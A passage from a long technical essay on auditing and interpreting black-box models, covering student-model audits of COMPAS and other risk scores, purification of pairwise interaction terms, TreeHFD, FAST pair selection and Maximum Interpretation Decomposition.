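The method also includes a test for inputs that the black box used but the auditor doesn't have. Suppose a score depends on drug use, which also predicts reoffending but isn't recorded in the auditor's data. The student will then underestimate drug users' scores, and the outcome model will underestimate how often they reoffend. Because the two models make errors on the same people, the test measures the correlation between their errors. It cannot detect an input that affects the score but is unrelated to the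 outcome, even though a defendant would have good reason to object to such an input.

### Scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores they had independent information about. Goel, Rao and Shroff had proposed a simple score for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police is carrying a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the person's clothing. Tan and colleagues computed this score for 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 features. The student recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, and zero for every other feature. This is an easy test, because an ordinary linear regression also reproduces the score perfectly.

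The Chicago score estimates a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 features and said that the score used eight of them. The student received all 16. Only its curves for the eight unused features, which include race and sex, were flat. Those features were informative in the outcome model, so a lack of information does not explain the student's flat curves.

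The table gives the RMSE between each score and several kinds of student.

| Score | Range | Linear | Single curves | With pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

For Chicago, the random forest's squared error is about 28% lower than that of the student with pairs, so the score has some structure that the additive student does not capture. The student still separated the features the score uses from those it does not.

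Neither test covers cases where the auditor lacks some of the inputs. When the student model is given every input, race does not have to substitute for a missing one. A harder test would delete one of the eight inputs from the Chicago data and check whether the curves for race and sex stay flat.

### Mortgages and the housing crisis

Lending Club, an online lender, rates the loans it finances and publishes data about them. Tan and colleagues used loans from 2007 to 2011 that had matured, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. They did not know the rating formula or its inputs, but the errors of the two models were nearly uncorrelated, which suggests that no important input was missing.

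The pair terms show that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime housing crisis, than for later ones. In the outcome model, the pair term for home ownership and loan year reaches 0.2 in log-odds, enough to raise a risk of 10% to about 12%. It is much smaller in the student. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its model as conditions changed.

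Part of the difference may also come from hindsight rather than delay. The outcome model was trained on defaults that happened after Lending Club had rated the loans. A rating from 2007 could not have reflected defaults in 2008 and 2009, however often the company updated its model. The interaction also matters little for prediction overall, since the outcome model has an AUC of 0.69 with or without pair terms.

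### Where COMPAS and the outcomes disagree

For COMPAS, the student and the outcome model agree about the number of prior offences, with overlapping intervals over most of the range. They also agree about age between 20 and 70, but at 18 and 19 the student's curve is low while the outcome model's risk appears to be highest. The two curves separate again above 70. The student assigns more risk to African Americans than the outcome model does, and less to white defendants. Gender has opposite effects in the two models, with the student assigning women more risk than the outcomes support and men less.

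Some of these differences depend on very few people. Of the fewer than 7,000 records, 3% are for people aged 18 to 20 and 0.5%, or at most 35 people, are for those over 70. Tan and colleagues treat the differences as leads to investigate and offer several possible explanations. In the outcome data, for example, very young age interacts strongly with gender, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. If COMPAS handles interactions poorly, it may give all teenagers low scores when the interactions justify low scores for only some of them.

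The student's low fidelity is a more serious problem. No student had an RMSE below 2 on the original data. If all ten scores were equally common, their variance would be 8.25, and a student with an RMSE of 2 would explain only about half of it. More data would not have helped much. Adding 3,000 people with scores but no outcomes lowered the RMSE only to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. A random forest did no better than single curves, so interactions among the recorded features probably don't explain the low fidelity either.

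The remaining explanation is missing inputs, and the test for them also supports it. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and at most 0.03 for the other three scores. These correlations are small, but even an important missing input can't produce a large one, because a yes-or-no outcome is largely unpredictable for any one person.

However, the test uses the size of each error and ignores its direction, so the correlation could have another cause. Reoffending is hardest to predict for people whose risk is near 50%, and a score that runs from 1 to 10 has the most room to differ from the student's estimate in the middle of the range. Both errors may be larger for the same people for these reasons alone. The low fidelity is stronger evidence, because a computer program calculates COMPAS scores without any random element. A flexible student with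 all the inputs and thousands of records should match the scores much more closely.

### What the public data leave out

Documents from Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, confirm that inputs are missing. Northpointe lists the main factors in the general score as criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The violence score uses a history of violence, a history of non-compliance, problems with work or education, and the person's age now and at first arrest. Neither list includes race or gender. The company, since renamed equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that the vast majority of the 137 items COMPAS collects concern people's needs.

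Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, checked which questionnaire items they could find in public records. They found all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

If the student model's data lack some of the items a score uses, the student can have a curve for race even if the score never uses race. Suppose a score adds 2 points for people who have trouble finding work. Among people of the same age and with the same criminal record, 50% of one racial group and 30% of another have this trouble. The first group then scores 0.4 points higher on average. A student model trained with data on race but not employment will assign those 0.4 points to race.

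Subtracting the outcome model's race curve from the student's partly addresses this problem. If trouble finding work predicts reoffending as strongly as its weight in the score implies, both curves will contain the same gap, and it will cancel. A remaining difference suggests that the score gives too much weight to something correlated with race, or leaves out something correlated with race that affects the outcome. The difference is therefore more informative than the student's curve alone, but it still can't identify the input responsible.

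Rudin and colleagues think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form of model, a sum of curves, but consider the analysis invalid because of the missing items. The model can attribute part of those items' effect to any recorded feature correlated with them, including age. To isolate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues use the lowest score at each age instead of the average. They assume that the raw score, from which COMPAS derives the 1-to-10 scale, is a sum of terms, and that all the terms except the two for age are zero or positive. Someone with no criminal record and the least risky answers to every question then has a score that depends only on age. If the data contain such a person at every age, the lowest scores trace the age curve, even though most of the answers are unknown.

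Rudin and colleagues' curve for the general score falls by 0.056 a year until about age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. It is highest for the youngest defendants, which contradicts the low risk that Tan and colleagues' student model assigned at 18 and 19. The small number of teenagers could explain the contradiction, as could missing answers that differ between teenagers and slightly older defendants. But Rudin and colleagues fitted their curve to only 100 people, and they could not check whether these people had given the least risky answers about work or drugs.

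Northpointe's practitioner's guide gives a formula in which the violence score is linear in age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the company's reply that this was an informal description and that the guide was not the place to discuss transformations of the variables. They reasonably infer that the actual dependence on age may be curved. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the lowest scores followed the criminal record somewhat more clearly. This suggests that their first analysis, which found only a weak dependence on criminal history, may have underestimated it.

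Data-entry errors may also lower the student's fidelity. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records who had the lowest possible violence score, including one with 40 prior charges. The documentation indicates that only the two age terms can reduce a score. If so, answers missing from the dataset can't explain these low scores. Someone may have entered the wrong data or left some out when the scores were calculated.

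### Race in later analyses

Rudin and colleagues also dispute ProPublica's finding that Black defendants receive higher scores even when other factors are equal. They object that ProPublica's regression assumed a form for the effect of age that doesn't match the data. The median age in the Broward data is 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so an error in the age term can show up as an effect of race. This objection does not apply to Tan and colleagues, whose age curve can take any shape.

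Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the COMPAS general score, then predicted the remainder with and without race as a feature. For boosted trees, the RMSE was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

But a small change in RMSE can correspond to a gap that matters to the people affected. Accounting for a gap of $d$ between two groups can lower the squared error by at most $d^2/4$, and here the squared error falls by 0.0144. If the whole improvement is real and comes from a constant gap between two groups, the gap must be at least 0.24. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the score changes by that much over about four years of age for defendants under 33. Rudin and colleagues' result is compatible with a score that doesn't use race, but it does not rule out the difference that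 Tan and colleagues found.

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, got a similar result with a different kind of student, boosted trees trained to predict whether a defendant had a low COMPAS score. The average size of the SHAP values for race was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race among the defendants. Being white raised the predicted chance of a low score. Their student was trained on the same public data and lacked the same answers, so this is not independent evidence that COMPAS itself responds to race.

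Causal analyses disagree about what the association means. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimate ranges for several kinds of effect that the data can't determine exactly. They attribute the higher scores of African Americans to a spurious effect, which arises from factors associated with both race and the score, such as birthplace. They find a direct effect for age. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that race does cause higher scores, and that models such as COMPAS amplify bias already in the data.

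Part of such a disagreement can come from the analyst's assumptions about which factors are consequences of race. If employers discriminate, trouble finding work is one way race affects the score. If race and employment are connected only through where people grew up, the association between race and the score that comes from employment is spurious. The student's race curve looks the same in both cases. In models with pair terms, even the sign of a COMPAS curve can depend on how the analyst separates the curves from the interactions.

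### Arrests as a yardstick

The comparison also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Tan and colleagues warn that these outcomes may reflect historical discrimination against African Americans, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest black people for the same behaviour, the outcome model overstates their risk, and the score exceeds their true risk by more than the curves show. The same doubt applies to the agreement about prior offences, because uneven policing would affect the records of both earlier and later offences.

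In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had processed its data on reoffending within two years. The mistake affects any outcome model trained on those data, whereas a student model trained only on the scores doesn't use the outcomes.

The finding about gender has the best independent support. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) revisits ProPublica's figures, in which 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years. This comparison checks the ratings directly against outcomes, so it needs no student model and missing inputs don't affect it. Research Outreach describes a study by Hamilton of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, which also found that COMPAS overpredicts women's risk. The county kept using the same scales for both sexes although a tool designed for women was available.

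A single gender curve may still be too simple. Xiong and Gao (2026, *Technical Report*) used a causal version of functional ANOVA to analyse reoffending in the COMPAS data. Under their assumptions, age accounts for 12.8% of the variation in outcomes, race for 5.0% and sex for 3.4%. Each figure includes interactions, as a total Sobol index does. Sex accounts for 10.3% among defendants under 25, compared with 1.9% among those aged 25 to 45. This fits the strong interaction between gender and very young age that Tan and colleagues saw in the outcomes. A score that treats men and women alike may therefore be most inaccurate for young defendants.

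### Why the student should include race and gender

Tan and colleagues argue that an auditor should give race and gender to the student, even though many organisations leave them out of their models. Leaving race out doesn't remove bias from the outcomes on which a model trains, and the model can learn that bias through correlated features such as income or education. The bias then spreads over many curves, where it is harder to find or correct. In their view, the main benefit of leaving race out is that the organisation can claim, incorrectly, that its model is unbiased. If the student includes race, some of the model's hidden dependence on race can appear in a single curve.

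A flat curve for race does not indicate that the black box is free of racial bias, although they suggest it would. The Chicago student's race curve is flat, which means that people with the same values of the eight inputs receive about the same score whatever their race, but the inputs may still be unfair. If the police arrest members of one group more readily and the score counts arrests, that group will have higher scores while the race curve remains flat. The auditor should therefore also compare the groups' average scores and examine the curves of the features that differ most between them. Any audit that relies on explanations can also be misled, because the audited party can shape a model so that its explanations look harmless.

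An auditor who can query the model can measure more directly how much a feature affects its outputs through related features, even if the model never uses the feature itself. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to do this without retraining the model. The method does require running the model on altered data, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS.

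## One tree model, several contradictory sets of curves

A curve can change sign without any change in the model, because a model with pair terms can store the same effect in more than one place. *SCAN* (2026), a paper on additive neural networks, gives a one-line example:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2+2).$$

Both sides give the same number for every pair of inputs. The curve for $x_1$ rises on the left and falls on the right, and the pair term makes up the difference. Requiring every term to average zero over the data doesn't help, because if the inputs are independent and average zero, every term on both sides already meets that requirement. Lengerich and colleagues raised this problem in November 2019 and proposed a method called purification for choosing one version.

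### AND, OR and XOR

The main example has two yes-or-no inputs. AND returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one is, and XOR returns 1 if exactly one is. Each row of the table is a complete additive model with a pair term.

| Apparent interaction | Constant | Each input's curve at 0 and 1 | Pair at (0,0) | Pair at (0,1) and (1,0) | Pair at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
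| OR | −0.75 | +0.25, −0.25 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| XOR | −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Purified | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

All four models predict +0.25 when exactly one input is 1 and −0.25 otherwise. Someone who saw only the AND version would conclude that each input raises the prediction, with a heavy penalty when both are 1. The OR version suggests that each input lowers the prediction, with a bonus when at least one is 1.

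We can also decompose the AND and OR functions themselves. Let $s$ be +1 when exactly one input is 1, and −1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common,

$$\text{AND} = 0.25 + 0.5(x_1-0.5) + 0.5(x_2-0.5) - 0.25s,$$

$$\text{OR} = 0.75 + 0.5(x_1-0.5) + 0.5(x_2-0.5) + 0.25s.$$

AND and OR have the same curves, and their interactions are both XOR, with equal strength but opposite signs. The interactions must cancel when the functions are added, because AND plus OR equals $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction. Lengerich and colleagues call the two interactions identical, which is correct except for the sign.

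This arithmetic changes how we should read a 2016 study by Wright, Ziegler and König, which used five formulas to test whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants. The results looked discouraging. One formula was the plain product $x_1x_2$, which is AND, and another was $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$. After purification, the interaction is equally strong in all four formulas that contain one, but the slopes of the curves range from 0.5 for $x_1x_2$ to 1.5 for $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$. Lengerich and colleagues therefore conclude that forests can find interactions, and find them more readily when the features involved also have strong main effects.

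Whether two inputs interact depends on the scale of the output. For positive inputs, the product $x_1x_2$ has an interaction, but its logarithm is $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, a sum of two curves. Similarly, a classifier can have no interactions in log-odds and several in probabilities, so a report on its interactions should state the scale.

### Purification on a table of four cells

Because trees split features at thresholds, the effect of a pair of features in a tree model is a table, with a row for each interval of one feature and a column for each interval of the other. Purification moves everything that a single curve could express out of this table:

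```
give every cell of the pair table a weight
repeat until every row and column has a weighted mean of zero:
    for each row:
        subtract its weighted mean from the row
        add that mean to the row feature's curve at that value
    for each column:
        subtract its weighted mean from the column
        add that mean to the column feature's curve at that value
centre both curves and move their averages into the constant
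```

Suppose a model has stored AND entirely in its pair table, so both curves are flat. The inputs are correlated, with (0,0) and (1,1) each making up 40% of the data and (0,1) and (1,0) each making up 10%. The last two columns of the table show how much each curve rises as its input goes from 0 to 1.

| Step | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Rise for $x_1$ | Rise for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
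| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Columns | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.64 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Rows | 0.06 | −0.26 | −0.54 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Columns | 0.12 | −0.31 | −0.49 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Limit | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the row for $x_1 = 1$, the value 1 has four times the weight of the value 0, so the mean is 0.8. Subtracting it leaves −0.8 and 0.2 in the row, and the curve for $x_1$ gains 0.8 at $x_1 = 1$. The column for $x_2 = 0$ now contains 0 with a weight of 40% and −0.8 with a weight of 10%, so its mean is −0.16. The mean of the other column is +0.16. After the column means are subtracted, the row means are no longer zero, so the procedure has to repeat. The predictions stay the same throughout. After the first column step, for example, the prediction for (1,1) is 0.04 + 0.80 + 0.16 = 1.

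In a model with larger interactions, purification starts with the terms that have the most features. It moves their lower-order parts down to pairs, then to curves and finally to the constant. The order of the categories doesn't affect the result. Purifying each model in a bagged ensemble and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first. The InterpretML package includes a purification function.

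Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough when the weights are equal along the rows or along the columns. One pass is also enough when the two features are independent, because subtracting the column means then leaves the row means at zero. For other weights, they prove that each iteration at least halves the amount still to be moved.

That cannot be right for strongly correlated features. With two yes-or-no features, each pass over rows and columns multiplies the remaining amount by the square of their correlation. The correlation in the example is 0.6, so each pass leaves 36% of that amount. At 0.92, the strength of the correlation between latitude and longitude in California, each pass would leave 85%. The procedure would still reach the same answer, but more slowly. The first iteration moved almost everything in simulations by Lengerich and colleagues, but the simulations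 used either uniform or independently drawn random weights, which contain no systematic correlation between features.

Park and colleagues instead remove the ambiguity while they fit their tree model. They require every term to meet the zero-mean conditions, because estimates of individual terms would otherwise be unstable.

### The choice of weights

Ideally, each cell's weight would be its true probability, but analysts seldom know it. Lengerich and colleagues try uniform weights, which are the same for every cell; empirical weights, which count the records in each cell; and the sum of the two. *SCAN* purifies with weights that multiply the observed share of the cell's row by that of its column, as if the features were independent.

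The invented housing table from the section on correlated inputs shows how much this choice matters. Its prices, in thousands of dollars, were 300 in the north-west, 100 in the north-east, 250 in the south-east and 700 in the south-west, which is open sea.

| Weighting | Weight of the sea | North minus south | West minus east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | −275 | +325 |
| Half uniform, half empirical | 12.5% | −251 | +301 |
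| Row share times column share | 16% | −250 | +300 |
| Empirical | 0% | −150 | +200 |

With uniform weights, the meaningless price in the sea nearly doubles the difference between north and south. Using the products of the shares as weights gives the same difference as partial dependence. With empirical weights, the sea has zero weight and doesn't affect the curves, but its cell in the pair table is also unconstrained. The curves add up to 450 there, so the remaining 250 stays in the cell, and a plot of the purified surface would show a peak in the sea. Such a plot should leave out cells without records.

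### Boosted pairs and main effects first

How much purification changes a model's curves depends on how the model learned its terms. Lengerich and colleagues compare two kinds of tree model that include pair terms. One is XGBoost with trees of depth two, in which each leaf depends on at most two features. Its training does not favour single-feature curves over pairs. Even if the labels are exactly the sum of an hour curve and a temperature curve, a tree may split on the hour and then on the temperature, which puts the effects of both in the pair table.

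The other is GA2M, the model type that includes the EBM. It fits the curves first and then fits pair tables to the remaining errors, so much less of the main effects can end up in the pairs. Some still does, and purification improves its curves on average.

In the California housing data, XGBoost's raw surface for latitude and longitude showed the highest property prices in the Pacific. Lengerich and colleagues attribute this to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. If the surface contains one high value for Los Angeles's latitude (about 34° N) and another for San Francisco's longitude (about 122° W), the two add up at 34° N, 122° W, which is open sea. Purification moves these values into the separate curves for latitude and longitude, and the peak disappears from the surface. The model's prediction there is still as high, so a purified surface can't be used to check whether a model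 extrapolates badly.

For COMPAS, they trained some models to imitate the score and others to predict reoffending. Many of the curves that boosted trees learned directly had the opposite sign from the other models' curves. After purification, the curves of the depth-two trees agreed much better with those of GA2M and of models without pairs. The choice of weights also changed the strength of many effects. The paper reports in one sentence that this choice occasionally changed their signs, and in another that it never did.

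The reversed signs may have another cause. The paper attributes them to "XGB", a label it defines as boosted trees with a single split. Such trees have no pair terms to purify, so if the label is correct, the reversals come from the learning algorithm, not from main effects hidden in pair terms. In either case, an auditor who subtracts one model's curves from another's, as Tan and colleagues did for COMPAS, should first purify both models with the same weights. Otherwise, part of the difference may only reflect how each model divides an effect between main and pair terms.

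The third data set, MIMIC-III, contains intensive care records, and the task is to predict whether a patient will die during the hospital stay. Purification visibly changed XGBoost's curve for age but not GA2M's. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of waste that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, is involved in many interactions. Its curve changed considerably even in GA2M, and around a value of 50 its shape depended on the weights.

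Purification also made some curves more jagged. Since it leaves the predictions unchanged, the jaggedness must already have been in the pair tables, where it was harder to see. A smooth curve from a model with pairs is therefore not evidence that the model responds smoothly to that feature. Lengerich and colleagues suspect that tree models estimate interactions too noisily, and suggest that smoothing the interactions could improve accuracy.

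### TreeHFD, one tree at a time

A large ensemble can have hundreds of thresholds for each feature. Its combined pair tables then have far more cells than the data can fill, and the weights become unreliable. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) avoids these large tables by decomposing each tree separately and adding up the results. It uses the functional ANOVA for correlated inputs, with the hierarchical orthogonality that Hooker used.

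For each tree, the algorithm collects all the thresholds for each feature. If a tree has three thresholds for one feature and two for another, they divide the features' ranges into four and three intervals, which form a grid of 12 cells. The tree's prediction is constant in each cell. Bénard proves that the terms of the decomposition are also constant in each cell if we replace the density of the data by its average over each cell. The task is then to find 20 numbers: one constant, four heights for the first curve, three for the second and 12 values for the pair.

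Write $F_\ell$ for the tree's prediction, $c$ for the constant, $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the heights of the curves and $g_{ij}$ for the pair. If record $t$ falls in row $i(t)$ and column $j(t)$, TreeHFD minimises

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(F_\ell(x^t)-c-a_{i(t)}-b_{j(t)}-g_{i(t)j(t)}\big)^2+\bar a^2+\bar b^2+\sum_i p_i\,\bar g_{i\cdot}^2+\sum_j p_j\,\bar g_{\cdot j}^2.$$

The bars denote averages over the records, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of records in each row and column. The first part penalises any difference from the tree's prediction. The rest penalises curves, rows and columns that don't average zero, the same conditions that purification enforces by repeated subtraction. The expression is quadratic in the 20 numbers, so an ordinary least-squares program can minimise it.

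Bénard proves that, for a fixed ensemble, the estimates approach the exact decomposition of each tree as the number of records grows, provided the algorithm leaves out no terms. The pair terms of a single tree are then exactly uncorrelated with their own curves. This is only approximately true for the whole ensemble, but more nearly so when the density varies little within each cell.

The proof assumes that the data have positive density everywhere in a rectangular box, which isn't true of the California data. Bénard argues that the decomposition also works for data with gaps because every leaf of a tree contains at least one record. But the grid is finer than the leaves, and Bénard acknowledges that some of its cells can be empty. The algorithm gives each empty cell the value of a neighbouring cell, so a cell in the Pacific might get its value from the coast.

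### Residuals and the comparison with TreeSHAP

Bénard tested TreeHFD on XGBoost models for nine public data sets. Using only curves and pair terms, it explained all but 0.1% to 3% of the variance in the models' predictions. Bénard compared it with a version of TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP values for trees, that separates pair effects from single effects. The table gives the largest correlation between a pair term and the curve for one of its two variables, which should be zero.

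| Data | Unexplained by TreeHFD | Correlation, TreeHFD | Correlation, TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 3% | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| California housing | 1% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Age of abalone | 1% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Parkinson's disease | 1% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

In the housing model, the pair term for latitude and longitude accounts for 16% of the variance of the predictions with TreeSHAP, but only 4% with TreeHFD. TreeHFD's longitude curve has a clear peak at San Francisco that is largely absent from TreeSHAP's curve. For the bicycle model, the two methods give similar curves, though TreeSHAP's are noisier.

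On a nutrition data set, TreeHFD explained 97% of the variance in an XGBoost model's predictions, but that model explained only 20% of the variance in the labels.

A test with a known formula gives a better idea of which curves are right. Bénard used six normally distributed inputs, each pair with a correlation of 0.5, and the formula

$$\sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4.$$

The correct curve for $x_3$ is $0.4(x_3^2-1)$, the same as for the product in the section on correlated inputs. Its variance is 0.32, and the purified pair's variance is 0.45. The correct curve for $x_5$ is flat. The table gives the mean squared errors with 5,000 records.

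| Method | Curve for $x_3$ | Pair $x_3$, $x_4$ | Curve for $x_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| EBM, trained on the labels | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

TreeHFD's total error over all terms fell from 0.79 with 500 records to 0.14 with 10,000. TreeSHAP's error stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 from 1,000 records onwards, so TreeSHAP appears to approach a different decomposition. This is not a flaw, because TreeSHAP was not designed to estimate the decomposition that TreeHFD estimates, but its pair terms are not pure interactions.

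### What a student leaves out

TreeHFD needs the thresholds and leaf values of the trees, so it can't explain a neural network or a proprietary score. Its software, treehfd, works with XGBoost models and requires the user to replace each categorical variable with separate yes-or-no columns. Ferrere and colleagues warn that such columns create fictitious interactions among themselves. Computing time also grows quickly with tree depth, though pruning can limit it.

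Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to images in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. They score each image for concepts such as "beak", train XGBoost on the scores, and decompose the trained model into one curve per concept. They drop terms with little variance and suggest adding a new concept where several existing concepts interact.

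Like a student model, the polynomial estimator by Ferrere and colleagues needs only the outputs of the model it explains. With curves and pairwise terms, it reproduced 92% of the variance of an XGBoost model for the bicycle data and 86% for the housing data, compared with about 97% and 99% for TreeHFD. The XGBoost models in the two papers were about equally accurate, so TreeHFD seems to benefit considerably from using the locations of the trees' splits.

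A student with only single-feature curves leaves out all interactions, while TreeHFD by default leaves out only terms with three or more features. With more than two inputs, their curves can also differ, because a feature outside a pair can carry information about that pair. In the six-input formula, $x_1$ and $x_2$ tend to have the same sign when $x_5$ is far from zero, which makes their product larger. A student without pair terms can therefore use $x_5$ to predict part of that product.

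We can calculate how much it would use. Apart from the sine, the student's curves have the form $c_i(x_i^2-1)$, and the best coefficients satisfy

$$1.5c_i + 0.5\sum_{j=1}^{6}c_j = b_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the covariance of the formula with $x_i^2$. This covariance is 1.5 for the first four inputs and 1 for the other two, which gives coefficients of 0.407 and 0.074. The curves for $x_5$ and $x_6$ should both be flat, so their combined squared error is $2 \times 2 \times 0.074^2 \approx 0.022$.

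This probably explains why the EBM's combined error for these two curves hardly changed between 20,000 and 40,000 records in Bénard's results. It stayed at about 0.025, while TreeHFD's fell below 0.001. The EBM fits its curves before its pairs, so its first stage has the same problem as the student, and the second stage does not undo the result. Fitting main effects first therefore keeps them out of the pair tables, but it can give a curve to a feature that is not in the formula.

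The student's curves are still the better summary for someone who will look only at single curves, because they come closest to the model's predictions. But a curve that isn't flat doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. An analyst can check this with TreeHFD, or by varying that feature alone and seeing whether the prediction changes.

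## Students that include pairs of features

A model with $p$ features has $p(p-1)/2$ pairs. The 12 features of the bicycle data form 66 pairs, and the 46 features of the pneumonia data form 1,035. Spending one minute on each pair's plot would take more than 17 hours for the pneumonia data, and most of the plots would probably show almost nothing. A readable student therefore has to leave out most pairs, so the analyst needs a way to choose which to keep.

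### Ranking pairs by what the curves leave over

*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed the GA2M model and a procedure for selecting its pairs. The procedure fits the single curves and subtracts them from the target values. It then fits a small model of each pair to these residuals and adds the pair that reduces the squared error most. It refits the whole model and repeats the selection until accuracy stops improving. The paper used true labels as targets, but a teacher's outputs can be used instead.

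Fitting 1,035 pair models in every round would take too long, so a faster test called FAST replaces them. For each pair, FAST cuts each feature's range once, creating four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries all positions of the two cuts and keeps the best. Running totals avoid most of the computation, because once the total for one quadrant is known, the other three can be found by subtraction.

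The four bicycle predictions from the first section leave residuals of +140 and −140 at 8 a.m., and −140 and +140 at 1 p.m. One cut between the hours and one between working days and days off put each residual in its own quadrant. The squared error falls from 78,400 to zero, so FAST ranks this pair highly.

FAST can underrate interactions that change direction more than once. If the residuals form a chessboard of four by four equally common cells, the best two cuts remove only a ninth of the squared error, although a full pair table would remove all of it. Correlated features can also lead FAST to select the wrong pair. In an example from Lou and colleagues, only $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact, but if $x_1$ is highly correlated with $x_3$, the procedure may select $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. Refitting after the correct pair enters should make the false pair less important, but its plot remains in the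 model. Models with a small number of pairs still predicted almost as well as the best unrestricted models on the data sets in the 2013 paper.

### Maximum Interpretation Decomposition

Maximum Interpretation Decomposition (MID) can include every pair at once. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, present a package for the programming language R that computes it from a model's predictions. For a student $G_m$ whose terms have at most $m$ features each, they define the uninterpreted variation ratio:

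$$\mathcal{U}=\frac{E\big[(F(X)-G_m(X))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(F(X))}.$$

MID of order $m$ is the set of terms that minimizes the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the student fails to reproduce. This share equals 1 minus the $R^2$ for fidelity. For the formula $x_1+2x_1x_2$ with independent inputs between −1 and 1, the smallest share is 4/7 at order one and zero at order two.

The terms must also satisfy a centring condition:

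$$E[f_u(X_u)\mid X_v]=0\quad\text{for every proper subset } v \text{ of } u.$$

This rule requires each single curve to average zero, as usual, and each pair surface to satisfy the hierarchical orthogonality condition that Hooker used for correlated inputs. The pair surfaces therefore need no purification afterwards.

The midr package describes each curve by its heights at a limited number of points, joined by straight lines, or by one height for each interval or category. It describes each pair of features as a surface over a grid. The student's prediction is then a weighted sum of heights, and the centring conditions become linear equations, one for each curve and one for each row and column of each grid. The package finds the heights for all curves and pairs together by solving a least-squares problem with these equations as constraints.

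### When several solutions fit equally well

If a table contains the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, any division of the temperature effect between the two curves gives the same predictions. Among these solutions, midr returns the one whose terms have the smallest total mean square. If the curves have shares $a$ and $1-a$ of the effect, that total is proportional to $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a=1/2$. Each scale therefore gets half the effect, even if the black-box model uses only one of them.

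This conflicts with a requirement in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (Iwasawa and Matsumori, 2024) that a good decomposition of a function of one feature contain only a constant and a curve for that feature. Asashiba and colleagues instead emphasise pragmatic stability, which means that two models that agree on every combination of features that can occur should have the same decomposition. A model that uses only Celsius and another that uses only Fahrenheit can make the same prediction for every possible record, so no method can have both properties. MID describes how predictions vary over real records and doesn't identify which column the model uses.

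Stability is a clear advantage when a model behaves erratically where it has no data. Asashiba and colleagues repeated Apley's test with neural networks and two nearly equal inputs. In all 50 trials, MID's curves were close to ALE's and to the true curves, while predictions for impossible combinations of inputs distorted partial dependence.

### The same squared error with different terms

SAS, MID and functional ANOVA for correlated inputs all minimise a squared difference from the model, but they allow different terms.

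| Method | Terms | Added to the squared error | Conditions on the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Single curves | A penalty for bending | Curves average zero |
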